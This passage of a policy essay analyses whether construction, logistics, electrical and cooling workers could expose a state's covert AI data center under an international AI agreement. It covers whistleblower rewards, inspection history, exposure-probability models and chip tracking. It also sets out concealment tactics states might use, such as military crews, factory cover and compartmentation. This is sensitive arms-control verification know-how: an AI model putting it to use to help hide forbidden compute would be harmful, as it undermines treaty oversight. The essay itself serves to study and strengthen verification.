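His argument from size is also weak. He points out that the complex is far larger than Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, but a cluster of 100,000 H100e would fit in 550 GB300 racks, which thousands of smaller bases have room for. He also thinks training for AGI would favour a single giant campus, while Scher and Thiergart consider it feasible to divide a training run among 20 sites. A credible report of the complex's electrical load would be much better evidence than its acreage.

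A correct report might not be enough if inspectors could not enter quickly. On 23 June 1991, Davis and Kay's team photographed boxed equipment through the fence of an Iraqi military facility, but the Iraqis refused to let them in. When the team got inside three days later, the facility was empty. Server racks weigh much less than Iraq's magnets, some of which weighed over 50 tons. The substation and cooling pipes would be harder to remove, and inspectors could use them to work out what had been there, as at Tarmiya.

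### A factory or a declared data center as cover

A smelter or other large factory could cut its production and use the freed power to run a cluster without the utility noticing. The factory's staff could become witnesses, since they might notice the fall in production and a hall they were no longer allowed to enter. A driver delivering servers to a smelter, or a contractor installing server cooling there, would also have reason to wonder what the equipment was for.

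The cover therefore works well against satellites and utility planners but poorly against anyone who sees the equipment. Specialists who visited the site would also be hard to fool, as Iraq found when it claimed that Tarmiya was a transformer factory.

A cluster declared as an ordinary data center would give outside workers much less reason for suspicion, because they would expect to see servers, generators and cooling there. Such sites are also common. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) reports that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. It counts 856 organisations involved in them, at least 88 of which have ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. Strider sells intelligence on such ties, so it has an interest in finding them. But if the count is roughly right, a military connection alone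 would not distinguish a secret cluster from many open ones.

How much a worker could expose would depend on what the state had lied about in its declaration. If it had declared a site for ordinary cloud servers, an installer who knew this and saw rows of GB300 racks would have clear evidence of a violation. If it had declared 10,000 accelerators but installed 20,000, the installer would need to know the total. That would be difficult if workers were kept to separate parts of the project, though a cooling contractor who had counted every coolant distribution unit might be able to work it out.

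For the state, the disadvantage of a declared site is that inspectors have a right to enter it. They could count the racks and check whether the power supply matches the declared number of chips. Inspections can still fail, as they did at Dimona, where Israel maintained through years of visits that its reactor was peaceful. But a chip count is easier to check than the intended use of a reactor, provided that inspectors can see every hall.

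The table shows which workers a military crew could replace, and what civilians in the same jobs could still learn under each form of deception.

| Group | Military crew | Compartmentation | Military base as cover | Factory as cover | Declared data center as cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Soldiers could replace nearly all of them | Location, but only part of the size | Location and floor area | Little, if the state reuses a hall | Location and size, with nothing unusual to report |
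| Logistics workers | Soldiers could drive the last stretch, but an importer still needs brokers | Number of chips in their own shipments | Quantity, and the address if they deliver to the gate | Servers going to an unlikely customer | Quantity, but not whether it exceeds the declaration |
| Electrical and utility workers | Soldiers could do much of the wiring, but not plan the grid supply | Load of one hall or line | A load too large for offices | Perhaps no change from outside, server racks from inside | A plausible load, unless they know the declared one |
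| Cooling workers | Soldiers could fit ordinary equipment, but liquid cooling needs specialist suppliers | Heat from one part of the system | More heat than a base should produce | Server cooling in the wrong kind of building | Rack count from the coolant units, but no obvious violation |
| Installers and repairers | Trained soldiers could do routine work, but difficult faults may need the manufacturer | Exact count for their own rooms | Accelerators, but not whether the state declared them | Accelerators where none belong | A violation only if they know the declaration |

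## Whether outside workers would report, and be believed

An electrician who recognises a hidden cluster still has to tell someone outside the state's control. Outside workers have less reason than laboratory staff to protect the project, because most work for firms that will be on another site next year and the cluster's success means little to their careers. But weak loyalty alone does not make people talk. The builders at the Greenbrier hotel guessed that they were working on a bunker, yet newspapers did not report it for three decades.

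Outside workers would also find it harder than AI researchers to reach a foreign verifier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. A researcher in that community probably knows foreign colleagues who could pass on a message and vouch for the sender, but a pipefitter probably doesn't. A verifier might also believe a researcher who said a machine was training a large model, but suspect that a driver who said the same was repeating a rumour.

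Many outside workers would not know that an agreement existed. The MIRI draft requires each government to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted fields and explain the restrictions. It has no similar rule for builders, hauliers or electricians, so a crew could install 100,000 accelerators without hearing that the state had to declare them. Manufacturers could print the rule and a contact address on every rack, but a state that made its own racks would omit this notice.

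### Rewards and protection in law

The United States already pays for some tips about smuggled chips. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, rewards people who report money laundering or breaches of sanctions. The law behind the programme defines a whistleblower as any individual who supplies information, which should include contractors and foreigners. But informants qualify only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, according to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports larger rewards. If BIS, the export control office, acts alone in fining a smuggler, the informant gets nothing.

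The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would let BIS pay informants directly. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*). The committee vote was 43 to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which lists no vote by the full House. In December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, but it did not name this one among them.

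The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, covers any individual, expressly including people who are not US citizens. A Malaysian driver or a subcontractor's electrician could therefore claim a reward. The reward would be 10 to 30% of the money collected from any fine above $1 million. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, according to IAPS. Even a shipment of three servers at $250,000 each could lead to a fine of $1.5 million and a reward of up to $450,000.

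To claim a reward, informants must come forward before any official asks, so the New Jersey warehouse workers who answered an undercover agent's questions would not have qualified. Informants may report anonymously, but the Commerce Department could require a name before paying. It could also share identifying details with foreign police who promised to keep them confidential, which would be dangerous for a worker whose own government was the violator.

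The bill would be more useful against smugglers than against a state. Rewards depend on the fines BIS collects, and IAPS admits that small foreign resellers with no American business are hard to fine. A foreign government would be even harder to fine. To protect workers from retaliation, the bill only bans employers from punishing them, and workers could enforce that ban in American courts. A freight forwarder in Singapore might report a shipment for the money, but an electrician at a state's hidden cluster would have little hope of payment and no protection against the police.

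Another American bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect AI companies' current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation. An electrician employed by a building firm would probably not qualify, because the AI company is only that firm's customer. American employment law would also give workers abroad little protection.

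The MIRI draft has much wider coverage. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers and anyone else with important information who reports in good faith, as well as their families. It specifically mentions concealed chips and undeclared data centers. It also cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent a report, and requires governments to offer whistleblowers asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. Retaliation would violate the agreement, but a state that was already hiding a cluster might not be deterred by a second violation, and asylum helps only people who can leave. Using the draft's domestic reporting channels would also be risky, since the government running them might be the one hiding the cluster.

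Baker and colleagues also consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own state. They favour narrow reports that do not become public, and they treat interviews and national intelligence work as separate ways to learn from staff. Interviews could also protect whistleblowers, because the government would find it harder to tell who had informed on it if inspectors spoke to every member of a crew alone and for the same length of time.

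### Tips and awards at the SEC

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the penalties collected in cases worth over $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That year it granted awards in 31 enforcement actions, as the law firm Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) notes. Phillips and Cohen also give figures for tips and payments:

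| Fiscal year | Tips received | People paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 24,980 | 47 | over $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | over $60 million |

In 2025 the SEC received about 560 tips for every person it paid. This ratio is not a true success rate, because an award can come years after the tip and some tips help investigators without earning a reward. The number of tips is also misleading. In 2024 two people sent about 14,000 tips and everyone else sent about 11,000, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* A treaty body would need a quick way to set aside such repeat reports. The House bill would let the Commerce Department bar people who had sent several reports that weren't credible.

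The SEC programme shows that people will report to a foreign government. It has received tips from over 130 countries, according to IAPS. China was among the five largest foreign sources in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. But reporting a company for fraud is much less dangerous than revealing a state secret, and the published totals do not show how many informants were drivers, builders or other outside workers.

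Three quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first used their employers' internal channels, according to IAPS. At a hidden cluster, reporting internally first would put the worker at risk. A supervisor who was in on the secret would learn who had noticed, and might move the worker off the site before a verifier heard anything.

In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip. IAPS treats this chip-smuggling case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward, but the tip could have come from a competitor.

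More tips would help only if officials had time to follow them up. One member of Congress said that BIS had 11 officers checking the use of American exports abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. The House bill would give the Commerce Department 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and a large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run long before then.

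### Interviews with Iraqi weapons staff

A treaty can let inspectors question people instead of waiting for volunteers. When Iraqi officials sat in on weapons inspectors' interviews in the 1990s and interrupted, some witnesses plainly felt intimidated. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in Iraq in private, to hold interviews abroad, and to help witnesses' families leave the country.

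The new right achieved little at first. On 27 January 2003, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his team had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad. All of them had said they would speak only at the government's monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing their government disliked, which is a reason a frightened witness may ask for a government minder.

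By 7 March, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week, when an American invasion seemed close. Blix still thought it was difficult to rule out government pressure on interviews inside Iraq, and said he would soon request interviews abroad. The inspectors left on 18 March without having held any interviews abroad.

Interviews abroad required witnesses to agree to go, and the Iraqi police could reach any relatives who stayed behind. The inspectors could not move whole extended families in secret. Blix had said early on that his team would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency.

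After the invasion, American investigators found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, so most of the people who had refused to talk in private had no hidden arsenal to reveal. A builder who refused to talk about a suspected AI site might also be hiding nothing.

The MIRI draft could repeat some of these problems. Its article on interviews covers researchers, not builders or electricians, and lets the home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. Answering candidly would be much riskier with a government official in the room. Foreign contractors would be easier to interview because inspectors could meet them in their own countries after the job, with the consent of a government that had no cluster to hide.

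A 130 MW cluster might involve 3,300 workers. Ten interviewers who each saw six people a day would need 55 working days to interview them all, but only about four days for the 250 workers of a 10 MW site. At the larger site, inspectors could start with the installers and cooling crews, who are the most likely to have seen the racks. They would need payroll records to find these workers, and the state could remove names from those records. Iraq gave Blix's team about 400 names from its old weapons programmes, although UN inspectors already knew of more than 3,500.

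### Curveball's invented laboratories

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on secret biological weapons laboratories built on lorries. The BND passed nearly 100 reports from him to the Americans, who knew him by the code name Curveball, but it would not let their intelligence officers question him. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell used his account to argue for action against Iraq. Al-Janabi admitted to *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had made the story up.

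His technical detail made the story persuasive, but analysts could check one of his claims. He said lorries drove in and out of a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, by a particular route. Satellite images showed a wall across that route. American analysts suggested the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. UN inspectors visited days after Powell's speech and found that the wall was real.

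His employment history was wrong too. An American presidential commission reported in 2005 that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed to have begun working on the laboratories. Another Iraqi defector appeared to support his account, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already labelled that defector a fabricator. Powell's speech used the second defector's account anyway.

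The BND once dismissed a correct warning about Libya's plant at Rabta, and American analysts accepted a false story that fitted what they already believed about Iraq. A verifier could likewise dismiss an electrician's true report or accept a false one, depending on what it thought of the accused state. Offering asylum protects honest witnesses but also gives others a reason to invent a cluster. A verifier could get a witness to safety first and make any permanent reward depend on what inspectors find.

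### What a verifier could check

A worker's report is much more useful if it contains facts that someone else can confirm. The worker doesn't have to know whether the site is legal, because a verifier can compare its address with the confidential list of declared sites.

| What the worker provides | What a verifier could compare it with | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Satellite images, declared sites, a visit | A hall inside an old factory may look unchanged from above |
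| Date of a large delivery | Satellite images from that week, freight records | The lorries may have carried something else |
| Photograph of a transformer's rating plate | The maker's sales records, the plate itself | The power may be for another use |
| Photograph of a rack's model label | Datasheets, the equipment in the hall | The worker may have taken it at a lawful site |
| Server serial number | Sales and warranty records, the server itself | Someone may have moved the label |

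Satellite images could confirm an outdoor substation, new cooling equipment or a burst of traffic on the date the worker gave, but not whether the building contained accelerators. An inspector inside could count the racks, read the nameplates and test a random sample of servers to check that they weren't dummies.

Serial numbers could help before anyone entered the site, as they did when Bloomberg traced the rack in Shanghai to its maker. Location software might make them more useful. According to Eastland, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American audits. If a worker photographed one of those processors at a secret site, a verifier could ask why the records placed it elsewhere. A state that made its own chips could avoid this check.

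A verifier can also check reports from different trades against each other. If an electrician described a 169 MW supply and a cooling contractor separately described about 40,700 tons of refrigeration, both figures would fit the same cluster of 100,000 H100s. But a careful liar could calculate matching figures from public datasheets, so the verifier would need to establish that the two workers had not shared a source.

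The details that make a report checkable can also identify the worker. Hundreds of people might know an address, but perhaps only six entered the room where the worker photographed a serial number. A verifier could protect the worker by using the photograph to choose the site and then asking for entry on other grounds, such as a substation visible in satellite images. If the images showed nothing unusual, the verifier might be unable to justify the visit without revealing that the report came from the crew.

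A confirmed address would not guarantee that inspectors could enter either. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to admit them, and other governments may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But an inspection requires consensus on the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, that rule would let either government block an inspection of its own hidden cluster.

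## How likely outside workers are to expose a hidden cluster

One credible report can be enough to start an inspection. The chance that somebody talks could therefore be high even if each worker is very unlikely to. The simplest estimate is:

chance of at least one report = 1 − exp(−N × p × t)

N is the number of people who know enough to make a useful report, p is the chance that each of them reports in a given year, and t is the number of years. Their product, Npt, is the expected number of reports, and the exponential function exp(−Npt) gives the chance of getting none.

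Suppose 5,000 people know about a hidden cluster for three years, and each has a chance p of reporting it in a given year. If p is 4 in a million, the expected number of reports is 0.06, and the chance of at least one is 6%. That chance rises to 14% if p is 1 in 100,000 and 78% if p is 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p for builders or electricians under an AI agreement. A verifier could probably estimate N, the number of people who know, to within a factor of five from the size of the site, but the values of p used here differ by a factor of 25, so p accounts for most of the uncertainty.

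A government planning a hidden cluster wouldn't know p either, and a chance of exposure anywhere between 6% and 78% might well deter a cautious government. Scher and colleagues expect the possibility of whistleblowing to deter violations.

### Grimes's three exposed secrets

The lowest value of p comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that huge numbers of people could not keep up a hoax such as a faked moon landing. His formula has two steps:

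yearly rate of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − exp(−t × yearly rate)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Peter Buxtun drew attention to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic methods at the FBI after writing hundreds of letters to his superiors. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with this.

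| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest p, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

With the FBI's value, the simple model gives a 97% chance that at least one of 5,000 people reports within three years. Grimes used the NSA's value for his main results because he wanted to favour the conspirators.

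He chose large headcounts for the same reason. The 30,000 people in the NSA case are the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 had known, p would be about 123 in a million, and the chance of a report from the 5,000 people in the example would be 84% instead of 6%.

Using only secrets that came out biases the estimate in the other direction. If nine similar programmes stayed hidden for every one exposed, p would be roughly a tenth as high, and the 6% would fall to 0.6%. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks his large headcounts more than make up for it. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and none involved construction workers or a government that could arrest an informant's family.

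Grimes's cases are also all public exposures, while a worker could tell a foreign government something that never reaches a newspaper. Two of the secret weapons sites give a rough comparison. Peenemünde's 12,000 workers over seven years make 84,000 person-years, so the one or two known informants imply a p of 12 to 24 in a million. The real figure was probably higher, since fewer people worked there in the early years and some informants may have left no record. At China's 816 plant, 60,000 soldiers had to keep the secret for up to 35 years. Even at Grimes's lowest value, 4 in a million, we would expect about eight reports, but none is publicly known. Chinese soldiers may have been less likely to talk than that value implies, or foreign intelligence services may have kept their reports secret.

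Grimes's formula also behaves oddly for very large groups. Its yearly rate cannot exceed 1, so the chance of exposure can never pass 63% after one year or 95% after three, however many people know. When p is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a 69% chance of exposure for the 5,000 people in the example, compared with 78% in the simpler model. The two formulas almost agree at the two lower values of p.

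In a separate error, the original paper's formula for groups that change in size let the total chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, although an exposed secret cannot become hidden again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces the single rate with a sum over time, which suits a building project better because the number of informed people grows as crews come and go. If that number rises steadily from zero to 5,000 over two years and stays there for a third, the total is 10,000 person-years instead of 15,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person-year, the chance of a report is then 63%.

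Later use of the lowest value adds no evidence for it. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) converted that value to a weekly rate without adding any new cases of exposed secrets.

### Soldiers, cover stories and shared fear

Replacing civilians with soldiers lowers p for the jobs that soldiers take over. The calculation then needs a separate term for each group:

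chance of at least one report = 1 − exp(−t × (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂))

Suppose a state gives soldiers 4,000 of the 5,000 jobs. If p is 4 in a million for the soldiers and 1 in 10,000 for the 1,000 civilians, the chance of a report within three years falls from 78% to 29%. Almost all of the remaining chance comes from the civilians.

That calculation probably overstates how much using soldiers reduces the chance of exposure. It treats all 5,000 people as informed, but the builders whom soldiers can most easily replace seldom are. If only 200 of the 4,000 builders would have understood the site, using soldiers instead of civilians reduces the chance only from 30% to 26%.

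A cover story, on the other hand, reduces N among the civilians who stay. If only 200 of them realise what they are working on, the chance of exposure is 6% even at a p of 1 in 10,000. But cover stories work worst on the installers and cooling contractors who handle the racks, so it may be hard to get N that low.

These figures are right only if each person decides independently whether to report the site, and people on a building site often don't. Fifty electricians may all take their doubts to the same supervisor. If the supervisor is in on the secret and persuades them that the site is lawful, none of them will report it. A single arrest could also frighten everybody out of reporting.

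Suppose there is an even chance that fear silences the whole workforce. If it does not, each person's annual chance of reporting, p, is 2 in 10,000, so the average is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one report from 5,000 people over three years is then 48%, compared with 78% when everyone decides independently. Adding more workers barely raises this chance, which cannot exceed 50%.

Grimes says his model leaves out people's motives and their effects on each other, and he suggests simulating individual conspirators instead. Workers can encourage each other, since a crew that sees one member reach safety abroad may be more willing to talk, but this helps only after someone has gone first.

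### Combining a report with other evidence

A verifier also has to decide how much to believe a report. A useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hidden cluster exists than if it does not. To combine several pieces of independent evidence, the verifier multiplies the odds by each ratio:

new odds = old odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

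Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a large cluster, and a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that one of them does. Each building then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding a cluster. Suppose also that workers would report a building with a cluster 5% of the time, and a building without one 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 50, so a report raises the chance that a building holds a cluster to only about 0.5%.

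A satellite image then shows new cooling equipment at the building, which is ten times as likely if the cluster is there. This raises the chance to about 5%. Finally, the verifier finds that thousands of accelerators are missing from the country's chip records, which is ten times as likely if the country has a hidden cluster somewhere. The missing chips don't show where a cluster is, but they raise the chance that the reported building houses one to 21%. These ratios are all invented, but the example shows how further evidence can turn a weak report into a good reason for a visit.

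The same evidence is much weaker for small sites because there are many more candidates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If the country in the example had 20,000 candidate buildings instead of 1,000, the same report, image and chip gap would leave the chance at 1.3%.

Suppose a second member of the crew confirms the report on the original building. If the first report is true, a colleague might confirm it 90% of the time. If it began as a rumour on the crew, the colleague might repeat it 60% of the time. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the chance from 21% to 28%. A cooling contractor from another firm would be less likely to have heard the rumour. If the contractor's report had a ratio of 20, it would raise the chance from 21%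 to 84%.

Reports from different trades can all be wrong in the same way. An electrician's report of a large load, a contractor's report of heavy cooling and a satellite image of the substation would all fit a lawful data center. To rule out that explanation, the verifier needs evidence about the site's declaration or its chips.

The absence of reports is also evidence that there is no hidden cluster, and its strength depends on p, the probability that a real cluster would have produced a report. If p is 78%, hearing nothing lowers a 10% suspicion to about 2%. If p is only 14%, the suspicion falls to about 9%, so a verifier could not be much reassured.

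Fake reports may also become easier to make. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. The argument is strongest for sources whom an intelligence officer can meet and question. An anonymous message with a photograph of a server rack may be less credible than it once was, because almost anyone could generate one.

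Even with good ratios, governments must decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks, a national security website, compares this to the nuclear test ban talks. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed over the number of inspections because each made its own political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed did not ban underground tests. A 21% chance might be enough to justify an inspection between friendly governments but far too low between hostile ones.

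### The AI Futures Project's estimate of diverted chips

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly. Its supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments acted competently.

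In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert project in the storyline has about 500,000. In the discussion that followed, a reader cited a median estimate of 1.5 million, and someone pointed out in reply that this figure did not yet account for detection.

The forecast refers to "unambiguous" evidence, and a driver's tip or an electrician's estimate would usually be ambiguous. The United States could therefore have several such reports without the forecast being wrong. In *Introducing Plan A*, the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the two governments would find most existing chips in data centers too large to hide and trace the rest through customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. He does not mention builders, drivers or electricians.

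Alexander describes investigators locating 98.5% of existing chips and assumes that the other 1.5% end up in a secret military project. That share is slightly above the top of the 80% range. The forecasters calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A decade would give workers much longer to talk. A 500,000 H100e cluster with hardware as efficient as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin might involve about 4,500 people, if it had the same ratio of workers to power as Stargate Abilene. Over ten years, they would have a 16% chance of producing a report at a p of 4 in a million, and a 36% chance at 1 in 100,000. But the example cluster could be used to violate the MIRI draft within hours, so a report would have to arrive during construction to prevent the violation.

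The forecasters expect technology to help later. One forecaster replied that by 2040, improved lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI auditing would make them very confident that no covert project existed. Without those tools, they thought a project of that size would very probably still come to light, but they were less sure. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews with building crews far more useful, but inspectors could not count on having them in the first years of an agreement.

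One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A did too little to stop such research. Another responded that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and a third thought about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make a sudden breakthrough on small machines less likely. If the first commenter is right, a dangerous project might need so few builders and so little time that outside workers would be unlikely to expose it.

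The forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects, that substantial uncertainty remains, and that more work could improve the analysis considerably. Their 80% range is therefore a summary of expert judgement, with no historical record of chip diversion under a treaty to test it against.

### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. As distributed training improves, many separate buildings can act as one cluster, so no single building has to be large. Covert data centers may be hard to detect anyway, and chips are more closely connected to the activity an agreement would restrict.

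A hidden cluster's power use may not expose it either. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power 100,000 H100s covertly. They also warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from something else.

Chip production is easier to watch because few companies can do it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They divide enforcement into controlling new chips, monitoring known chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as clusters shrink. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

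The weak point is the chips that companies sold before tracking began. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million accelerators it had counted to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is ten times the size of the example.

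Chip tracking and outside workers would make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Sales records could show that a distributor had received 10,000 more accelerators than it could account for, but a driver might be the only person who knew where they went. Software on the chips could also report their location, but Scher and Thiergart warn that somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could fake it. A technician working in the hall would know the real location.

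The argument for tracking chips is strongest before a state has hidden any. Once the accelerators have left the tracked supply chain, the verifier has to find them, and workers become more useful. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other country's cooperation. Human sources could be one way, but only if officers can reach them.

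### Many small sites

Splitting the example cluster across 13 sites of 10 MW would hardly change the chance that somebody reports something, because the total number of workers would stay almost the same.

If the state split the cluster evenly across 13 sites, a worker at one site could reveal only a thirteenth of the chips, and the state could keep using the other 12 sites unless investigators found a connection between them. On the other hand, 13 crews under different supervisors would be harder to silence with one lie or threat, so their decisions about whether to report might be closer to independent. A supplier who had delivered to several of the sites would be an especially valuable witness because they could link those sites.

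MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers much smaller units, each below the draft agreement's original limit of 16 H100e. The draft already prohibited linking such units to train one model, but each could look lawful to inspectors who found it alone. MIRI added the limit on accelerator memory to the draft to make this kind of training harder. It expects the change to nearly double the cost of training a frontier model this way and to increase the number of sites fivefold.

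An operation of that kind would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. MIRI correctly argues that a state could not guarantee every technician's silence, but a state willing to take risks does not need a guarantee. If 500 technicians looked after 20,000 sites and each understood the operation, the chance that at least one would report it within three years would be 14% at a p of 1 in 10,000 and 1.5% at a p of 1 in 100,000.

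Many technicians might not understand what they were working on. A person who serviced one small server would have seen nothing forbidden. One who visited 40 similar sites for the same customer might become suspicious, but the state could give technicians a cover story or divide the visits among more of them. MIRI also expects inspections of one unit to reveal network connections to others, so a single report could still expose the operation. MIRI considers long-term secrecy highly unlikely, but it bases that judgment on several safeguards combined, including the registration of most existing chips, and technicians alone would not justify that much confidence.

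### The size at which workers stop adding much

The table below estimates how many workers a single site using H100s would involve, and their chance of producing a report within three years. It scales Abilene's ratio down and generously counts every worker as informed. The last column describes how Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site of that size to look from outside if nobody tries to hide it.

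| Cluster size (H100e) | Workers | Chance at p = 1 in 100,000 | Chance at p = 1 in 10,000 | Outside appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,300 | 9% | 63% | Easy to distinguish |
| 10,000 | 330 | 1% | 9% | Cooling equipment unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.1% | 1% | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 3 | 0.01% | 0.1% | Fits in a 12-metre container |

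At 100,000 H100e, outside workers could meaningfully raise the chance of detection if p is near the upper value. At 10,000, they are a useful addition to satellite images, but a verifier should not expect any of them to report the site. Below about 1,000, they add very little to the chance of detection, even if all of them understand what the site is. Newer chips raise these thresholds because the same computing power needs a smaller building and fewer people.

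Satellites become less useful over much the same range. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that their 10,000 H100e boundary comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. If operators actively conceal their clusters, inspectors can't confidently rule out even those of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

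Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes highly even for clusters as small as 16 H100e. A cluster that small has so few potential witnesses that the rating makes sense only as a measure of how valuable a report would be if one arrived. It would be valuable because satellite images and utility records would be unlikely to reveal the cluster.

To find small clusters, investigators would probably do better to seek out people who handle chips than to wait for construction workers to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It suggests sting operations to catch chip owners willing to sell or rent to covert projects. A reseller approached by someone posing as a secret buyer could become a witness or a suspect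 before any electrical work began.
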